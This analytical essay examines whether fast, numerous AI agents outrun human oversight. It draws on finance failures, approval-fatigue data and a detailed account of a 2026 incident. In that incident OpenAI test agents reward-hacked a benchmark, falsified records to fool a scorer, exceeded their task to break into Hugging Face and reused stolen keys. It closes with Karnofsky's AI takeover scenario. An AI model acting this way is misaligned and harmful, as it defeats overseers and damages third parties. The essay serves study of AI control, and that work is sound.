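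The agents keep working while people notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. If these four steps take T hours, N copies running at s times human speed do N × s × T hours of human-equivalent work before anyone stops them. Suppose noticing takes half an hour, understanding takes an hour, and deciding and acting take another half an hour. In that time, one agent at human speed does two hours of work, while a thousand agents at 50 times human speed do 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years for one person.

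Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, calls the difference between the speed of a process and the speed of its control a "cybernetic gap". His example is an empire that loses a province because rebels can raise an army before its troops arrive. He argues that an organisation is unlikely to cope with a challenge that develops faster than its leaders can notice it, understand it and react to it. He also describes "ethical gaps", which open when computers pursue goals faster than people can work out what the goals should be. Only relative speed matters, so nothing would change if the process and its control both became ten times faster.

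Speed and number affect the four steps differently. Having many agents mainly makes mistakes harder to notice, because one agent's mistake is hard to find among a million sessions that look normal. Understanding what happened is harder mainly because of speed. If an engineer opens an agent's log an hour after something went wrong, an agent working at 50 times human speed has already added more than a human working week's activity to it.

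Decisions take time even when the facts are clear. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just about enough for a telephone call between the two governments. A missile takes five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi.

The last step can be as quick as cutting the power, but people may be afraid to take it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards. The more work the copies do, the more work stops when they are shut down. A late correction can also make things worse. Someone with slow reactions who is steering a boat turns too far one way and then too far the other, because each turn responds to a situation that has already passed.

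### Ten working weeks in a night

An agent running at 50 times human speed does 400 hours of thinking while its supervisor sleeps for eight. That is ten 40-hour working weeks, so by morning the supervisor is as out of date on the work as a manager returning from ten weeks away.

This assumes that the agent never has to wait. If waiting takes up a tenth of the job, then by Amdahl's law the speed-up drops from 50 to about 8.5, and the agent does about 68 hours of work overnight. An agent that matched METR's May 2026 record of 16 hours would also probably go wrong in a 400-hour project long before morning, with nobody there to correct it.

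Reading the output is no easier. People think in words at about 380 a minute, so a thousand copies at ten times that speed produce

1,000 × 10 × 380 = 3.8 million words a minute

It would take about 15,200 people, each reading 250 words a minute, to read all this as it appeared. Since the agents also work nights and weekends, that means about 64,000 employees on 40-hour weeks. Each agent writes enough to occupy 15 readers, so even one supervisor per agent would fall far behind.

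But nobody has to read everything, because most of those words are intermediate reasoning. The 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent each other 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or about 510 a minute. At ten seconds a message, 85 people could have skimmed them all as they came in. They would have caught an agent that announced it was breaking into a server, though perhaps not one whose mistake looked like ordinary mathematics.

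### A slow chief executive and a fast prisoner

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. As Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*, weeks of work pass while the chief executive sleeps. The employees mean well, but they can't wait that long for every decision, so they find ways to work around their boss, and the company ends up more or less running itself. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

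The story describes a passive loss of control, in which nobody rebels and the company doesn't need to be clever. Aguirre's wider argument is about superintelligence and also depends on the AI thinking more deeply and strategically than people, so only the part about speed applies to a PhD-level system. He lists five requirements for meaningful control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Speed does the most harm to people's ability to understand the system and override its decisions. A limit that people set in advance works at any speed, as long as the system can't find a way round it.

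The analogy has an important flaw because an AI developer, unlike a chief executive, can freeze its whole operation overnight. It can pause every copy at six in the evening and restart them at nine the next morning, and the agents will carry on from where they were. This loses 15 hours of output a day, and a competitor may decide not to accept that loss. Whether human supervision falls behind therefore depends on competition at least as much as on speed.

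Real executives also oversee far more work than they can follow. A company with 10,000 employees does about 40 years of one person's work every working day, and its directors keep control through budgets, audits and limits on what each person may sign. These controls help Aguirre's chief executive less, because ordinary auditors work as fast as the people they audit.

To consider control from the AI's side, Vinge imagined a person locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, whose keepers think a million times more slowly. He argued that, over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, the prisoner has almost two years to prepare the next sentence for every minute the keepers experience.

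A speedup of a million is far beyond present AI. At 100 times human speed, a minute of the keepers' time gives the prisoner an hour and 40 minutes to think, which is a real advantage in an argument but not an irresistible one. The prisoner is also short of information. Even at a million times human speed, if the keepers take a minute to answer a question, the prisoner learns one new thing about them every two years of its own time, and thinking harder about the same few facts must eventually stop helping. Sandberg makes this point about fast computing in general, arguing that a decision can't sensibly come before the information it depends on.

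The keepers could also refuse any advice they didn't fully understand, but they would then lose much of the benefit of keeping the prisoner. The comparison also understates the danger, because most agents aren't locked up. Their users give them passwords, internet access and a command line so that they can do their work.

### Two failures in finance

Stock markets have for years run on software much faster than the people supervising it, and they have had accidents. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast, according to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down.

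A single firm set off the fall in prices while trying to protect itself against losses. It used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official account of what followed. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, as prices fell rapidly. The market's "fundamental" sellers had sold 80,000 contracts net, while the fundamental buyers had bought only 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised.

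The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it helped because some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers came forward. It came in time because the exchange had chosen the trigger in advance. The pause did not correct the program, which kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. It also applied to only one contract, and a second crisis was beginning in individual shares. In June the SEC approved a rule for individual shares that required all US exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney (2010) describes.

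That rule didn't protect Knight Capital, a trading firm, on 1 August 2012. Knight had left a disused function in the software that sent its orders to the market, and a faulty update in late July reactivated that function. The software could then no longer detect when it had filled an order, the SEC explains, so it kept sending more. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that, while processing 212 small customer orders, the software made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

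By the time Knight stopped the faulty trading, it had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It also had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it would have to buy back. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, according to the SEC, or about $10 million for every minute of the fault.

Knight's supervision began to fail before the market opened, when its system sent employees 97 automated emails that identified an error. Employees generally didn't read the emails when they arrived because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Once trading began, the technology staff tried to work out what was wrong while the orders kept going out. Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk, but the tool wasn't connected to the order system and so couldn't stop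 trading at a set limit, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Neither program had anything like a student's intelligence. Speed and access to the market were enough to cause an expensive accident, so the argument about accidents doesn't depend on how clever each copy is. The flash crash also shows that an automatic halt can contain an accident before anyone understands it. People work out beforehand what should trigger the halt, so a machine only has to detect the trigger and act.

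Halts work best when the trigger is easy to define. An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash starts, and nobody wants a person to make that decision. The 2010 rule did not help Knight because it applied to the price of each stock, while the clearest sign of trouble was the size of Knight's own positions. Sandberg warns that market circuit breakers stop the events that somebody described in advance but may let anything else through, which creates a false sense of security.

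Another advantage of exchanges is that every trade passes through a system that can reject it. Agents working on thousands of companies' computers have no such shared gateway. Their developer can still cut them all off, but only while they run on hardware it controls.

### Slowing the agents down

People can also slow the process down so that they can keep up with it. Sandberg cites compulsory delays on stock exchanges, which remove the advantage of high-frequency trading, as proof that governments can impose speed limits on computers. In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* (2025), Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to run AI systems, partly so that they can't operate too quickly. Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps.

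Even modest delays have a large effect on a fast system. Suppose a job needs 100 hours of human thought and ten one-hour waits for a signature. A person finishes in 110 hours. An agent that thinks 100 times faster spends one hour thinking and ten waiting, so it finishes in 11 hours, only 10 times faster than the person. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations, where compulsory waits for authorisation held back the most capable agents disproportionately. Simulation results mostly reflect their designers' assumptions, but the arithmetic above supports this one.

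The delay improves safety only if someone uses the hour to check the AI's work. It also removes nine tenths of the speed that customers are paying for. Vinge thought the competitive advantages of automation were so compelling that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. Finance gives some reason to doubt this. Speed is very valuable to traders, yet exchanges adopted trading halts, and the 2010 rule applied uniformly across all US markets, so no exchange could win business by ignoring it. But no comparable authority covers every AI developer in the world.

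### Asking a person first

A less demanding rule would have agents wait for human approval only before irreversible steps. Suppose a thousand copies each do 100 tasks a day, and one task in a hundred includes such a step. That makes 1,000 requests a day. If each takes five minutes to review, about ten people can handle them, but a million copies would need about 10,000 people.

Those people might not really think for five minutes, though. Coding agents already ask their users for permission, and most users rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

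Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

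The testers weren't using their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the decline during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. It also agrees with older research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it.

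Many users no longer approve each action an agent takes. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. Experience seems to encourage this. New users auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is above 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's account of an Anthropic study from February 2026. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They watch and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. This is a reasonable way to supervise one agent working at a readable pace, but it would fail with a thousand fast agents.

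*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

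Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, which is often what the user wants, but someone who rejects one command may be objecting to the whole idea.

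People review more carefully when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 3% of the agent's individual requests but 39% of its plans. Asking people only about irreversible steps should therefore lead them to judge each request more carefully, particularly if it describes what a command will do instead of showing its text. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger warnings or a second confirmation for such steps. Somebody still has to recognise which steps are irreversible, and that can depend on a detail such as where the backups are.

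### Checking samples and results

Supervisors can let the agents work and review only a small part of what they do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes this as normal practice at the leading laboratories, where other AI agents usually check the work before people do.

Sampling takes longer to find rare faults than common ones. In the earlier example, a million copies cause 100 failures in 100 million tasks a day. Reviewing one task in a thousand would mean 100,000 reviews a day, which would take about 1,000 people at five minutes per review. On average, they would find one failure every ten days, after about a thousand had happened. If a shared fault made 5,000 copies fail in one day, the sample would include about five of those failures. The reviewers would still have to recognize the common cause before the other copies finished.

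Checking results takes less effort than checking actions, because a company can test the finished program and ignore how the agent wrote it. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code. An agent could copy a customer's password into a public file while writing a program that passes every test. Checking results also happens after the agent has acted, so it helps only with harm that people can repair.

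### Supervision by machine and the pressure to automate

Only other AI systems can read 3.8 million words a minute, so they would have to do the supervising. Sandberg observes that real organisations already rely on fast, low-level parts for problems that the top level is too slow to handle. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did no worse late in a session than early on.

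The experiment also shows that a tired person may add little to the checker. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker let through, so a command would have got past both about 10% of the time. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16, so the two evidently tended to miss the same commands. People who rely on an AI supervisor also face the original problem again, because they have to know whether the supervisor is working, although they have fewer reports to read.

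Commercial pressure favours automatic checking over human approval. Anthropic says that users on its business plans who adopted automatic checking submit about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the keenest users adopted it first. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai says he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". He usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks in when he needs to. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps.

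In this case the pressure replaced a safeguard that barely worked with a better one, at least by Anthropic's own tests. It could just as easily remove a safeguard that works, because waiting a day before an irreversible step slows the company every time and prevents a disaster only rarely. Some users keep the slower check where a mistake would affect other people. Kai switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews code for another team, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

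## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts over a million AI models and datasets. The incident is the closest thing so far to a test of the argument from speed and copying, because many copies pursued an aim that no person had given them, and people found out late.

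Most of what the public knows comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and also set it out in a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs events from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave.

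### A test that some agents couldn't pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym tests on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It ran both models without the safeguards that its customers' models have, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

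Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness involved didn't allow an attack. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove the reward hacking.

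### From one message to 1,200 agents

Agents that were stuck noticed traces of other agents in a service that supplied them all with software, and some began leaving notes there. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, one posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

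If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents used the board. A test with a hundred agents might have produced no board. But the board was not an isolated case, since other agents had started a separate one five hours earlier, and agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May.

Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the test designers' paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to learn how the scorer they had imagined worked and how to fool it, and none of this improved their scores. This was a correlated failure, in which one wrong guess spread by message and misdirected the whole group.

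The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Nineteen hours later, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, another agent began running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

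The agents did little lasting damage. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The agents also read internal data and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

### How the agents divided the work

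About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the group's main coordinator. While active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

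The agents also invented rules as they went. An agent could claim ownership of a piece of shared equipment, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. They set up personal mailboxes, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules worked only some of the time. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way, much as large teams had in experiments.

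Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer agreed to an experiment that the group expected to permanently end its chances of passing, an outcome they called "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget but believed it had already spoiled its own result, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An early volunteer tried to make its machine restart, and the others never heard from it again, so they warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

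Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They had no single agent to compare the group with, but at least one of their examples is convincing without a comparison. An agent's run ends when it hands in its answer, so it can't observe how the answer is marked. Some agents arranged for information about the marking to reach the board after they had finished, where agents that were still running could use it. A single agent couldn't do this however long it ran. This example supports premise 4 better than most of the experiments with teams do.

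The break-in is weaker support, because it depended on a few agents that each made a breakthrough. Having many agents helped there mainly by providing more tries and by letting the others reuse the one that worked. The group also failed at some things it tried. By 13 July, for example, it still had no way to erase earlier cheating from an agent's record.

### Why so many joined in

Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack escalated, over 90% joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation.

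A few agents refused to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. In about 1,300 transcripts, however, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

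The agents also falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and the agents said they meant to deceive the automatic scorer. They seldom wrote about hiding anything from people, but a person reading those transcripts would also have seen the false entries.

Premise 5 therefore held in this case, though one incident is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software that customers get.

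### When people noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, and another six days after it ended.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp that agents were communicating |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to a security test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
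| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face recognised an intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | An alert showed OpenAI unusual activity in the rebuilt service | It began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

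Ten days passed between the first message on the main board and the alert that led OpenAI to act. Premise 6 holds for this incident, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with speed. The agents averaged about ten messages a minute. Two people on duty could have skimmed them all at ten seconds each, although the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that is hard to follow without context. But nobody was reading the board. In June, people noticed the problem, understood part of it, and decided it could wait.

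OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitors since studying the incident.

Hugging Face was quicker, taking a little over two days from the first break-in. The attack peaked on a Saturday. According to the company's technical report, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of its security system raised signals during the attack, but the alerts weren't given high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

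Hugging Face's staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents did this analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The first models the company tried had developer safeguards that blocked its requests, because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run.

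Neither investigation measured how much faster than people the agents worked, so the incident is poor evidence for premise 2. But the number of agents alone would have been enough to overwhelm a human team. If 500 agents work for 13 hours at human speed, they do 6,500 hours of work, which would take one person working full time more than three years.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI across three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the gaps they point out. One gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which they also couldn't run themselves.

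The agreement left out several questions that matter for the argument. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how OpenAI responded.

The investigators accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote to their report, they admit they worried that the investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. They say they stand by their findings.

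A more basic difficulty was that many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had them read by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from a copy of the board itself. The account of the agents' motives is less reliable because it depends on labels that an AI assigned and that nobody had time to check carefully.

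Hugging Face's account, based partly on logs it recovered itself, agrees on the dates and the general course of events but differs on the motive. It describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer. Even after weeks of study, Hugging Face also wrote of "the agent" in the singular, although hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

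### A failure of ordinary security

Many commentators think the incident reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI turned off its safeguards, built its containment badly, and then described the result in a way that advertised its models. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Cal Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue* also criticizes OpenAI's sloppiness and adds that no agent went rogue, since ExploitGym systems exist to get round restrictions and break into servers.

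The agents benefited from other people's carelessness. They also used accounts on other services, and in several of these cases "the front door was left open", according to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. At Hugging Face, a setup error had given one shared account far too much power. noze considers that error more important to the outcome than any of the previously unknown flaws the agents discovered.

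The two investigations appeared four weeks after Klonick wrote. They support much of her case against OpenAI but are harder to reconcile with Newport's view. ExploitGym's instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness, and many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Easy access doesn't explain everything either, because the agents also found previously unknown flaws in the software of both Hugging Face and an outside supplier. An average PhD student can't find such flaws on demand. So the incident doesn't show that a population of PhD-level agents would have escaped, although leaving notes and dividing up work take much less skill.

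The argument about accidents hardly depends on whether the models or the security were to blame. Agents will often run in places with forgotten passwords and badly configured accounts, and a large group of agents can search for all of these at once. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the agents' speed and autonomy were new but their methods were not, and recommends familiar precautions such as giving each account as little access as possible. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that a complex, tightly connected system will sooner or later produce.

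The choice of explanation matters more for policy. The day after OpenAI admitted its role, two members of the US Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick fears that such laws target an overly powerful machine when the problem was a careless company. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, and liability for harm to others. The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the law against computer fraud. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped.

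### A passing score, not power

The attack faded before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some of those agents saw that their access no longer worked and waited for it to come back.

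The agents' aims were also narrow. The group's first coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest once other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted power would have valued the access for its own sake. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the AI analysis labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared equipment. Access had therefore become a common subgoal, though it still mostly served the test.

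On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software service. From there they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Each agent's run was temporary, but later agents could use its notes and stolen keys to continue its work, even if they ran a different model.

People could still shut all this down once they understood it, but doing so took more than a week. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

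## Whether fast, numerous, ordinary minds could take lasting control

OpenAI needed more than a week to shut down all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though they were only trying to get a passing score. In 2022, Karnofsky had concluded that a far larger population of AI systems seeking control could defeat all of humanity, even if none was cleverer than a capable person.

### Karnofsky's argument

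*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Karnofsky published on his blog Cold Takes, starts from a company that builds an AI able to do whatever a person could do by working remotely from a computer. He supposes that this happens around 2036. His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Training takes about 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that trained the system could therefore run one copy for

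10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 320 million years. It could equally run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky thinks each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, which might bring their number into the billions, and they could work out how to run more copies on each chip. Their "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one. With those resources they would find places to run where nobody could shut them down, and build enough military strength to overpower everyone else. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

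Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, even across companies. He leaves why they would want this to later essays. He concludes that an attempt could succeed, without claiming that anyone should expect one. He thinks this is reason enough to worry, since very few things could end civilisation if they tried.

That is a good reason to investigate, but the argument depends mostly on its two assumptions. If only 1% of 300 million copies are hostile and the rest keep working for people, 3 million copies face 297 million equally capable opponents, plus the humans.

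His comparison of populations also leaves out the parallelisation penalty. If Ord's range for teams of AI agents held for teams this large, which nobody has tried, 300 million copies working on one project would get as much done as 17,000 to 860,000 copies would without the penalty. Many of the copies' tasks, such as earning money, are separate jobs that suffer much less from it. But a campaign against the world's governments is closer to a single project, and it would last for months or years, while the agents of 2026 finish a two-day software task about half the time. There also couldn't be enough copies yet, since a developer with a tenth of the world's newest AI hardware could run 3 to 17 million frontier agents, not several hundred million.

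### Switching the copies off

The most common objection is that people own the data centres the copies run in and can cut the power. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the copies but expects a large population of them to find a way round it. The copies would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people do before a revolution. Meanwhile, some might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or work for themselves on a company's servers while appearing to do their assigned jobs. Once the copies had enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries.

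All this depends on staying hidden for a long time, and a large population is hard to hide. At late-2026 prices, a million frontier agents would cost at least $80 billion a year to run, which someone would notice. The price of a fixed level of ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, however. After two more years at that rate, a million agents of the same ability would cost about $470 million a year, which a criminal organisation or a careless large company might overlook. But by then the people looking for them would have much better models to help.

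METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 to find out whether agents could hide inside an AI company. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found it plausible that agents inside these companies were both able and inclined to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents could not have avoided detection indefinitely, according to a Meetup notice for a talk by the METR researcher Thomas Broadley. Models have improved a lot since METR did this work. In July, OpenAI's agents used a message board for ten days before OpenAI acted, and they weren't trying very hard to hide it from people.

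Detection is only useful if people then agree to shut the systems down. In his second Hinton Lecture, on 10 November 2026, Christiano said this agreement could be hard to get, especially if AI systems interfered with efforts to reach it (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Each country and company would also fear falling behind those that kept their systems running. For now, shutdown is a strong defence against agents that people discover within weeks, but it would be weaker against a population of agents that had spent years becoming useful to everybody.

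### Industry, war and power

Control of the world depends partly on steel, fuel and soldiers, and a population of office workers has none of these. A new weapon has to be designed, prototyped, tested and manufactured. Faster thinking speeds up only the design, so by Amdahl's law the other steps limit how much sooner the weapon is ready. New products also need customers and often a regulator's approval. The workers' income is also less certain than Karnofsky suggests, because several hundred million more engineers and traders would drive down pay in both jobs, and one trader's profit is often another's loss.

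Larger numbers don't guarantee victory in war, either. China had more than ten times Britain's population when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Britain's industry had given it better ships and guns, so the example also shows that a lead in technology can help the smaller side win. The copies might gain such a lead through research, but they would first need somebody to build what they designed.

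Karnofsky replies that the copies needn't build an industry from nothing. Companies will want AI to run factories, robots and vehicles, and armies will want it to operate drones, so people may hand over much of the equipment. The copies can also hire or recruit people to do physical work. This reply is more convincing for the 2030s than for 2026, when most power stations, mines and tanks still need human crews. The copies' chips also need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an attack that wrecked the human economy would soon stop the copies too. To rule, they would have to keep the economy working, which is much harder than wrecking it.

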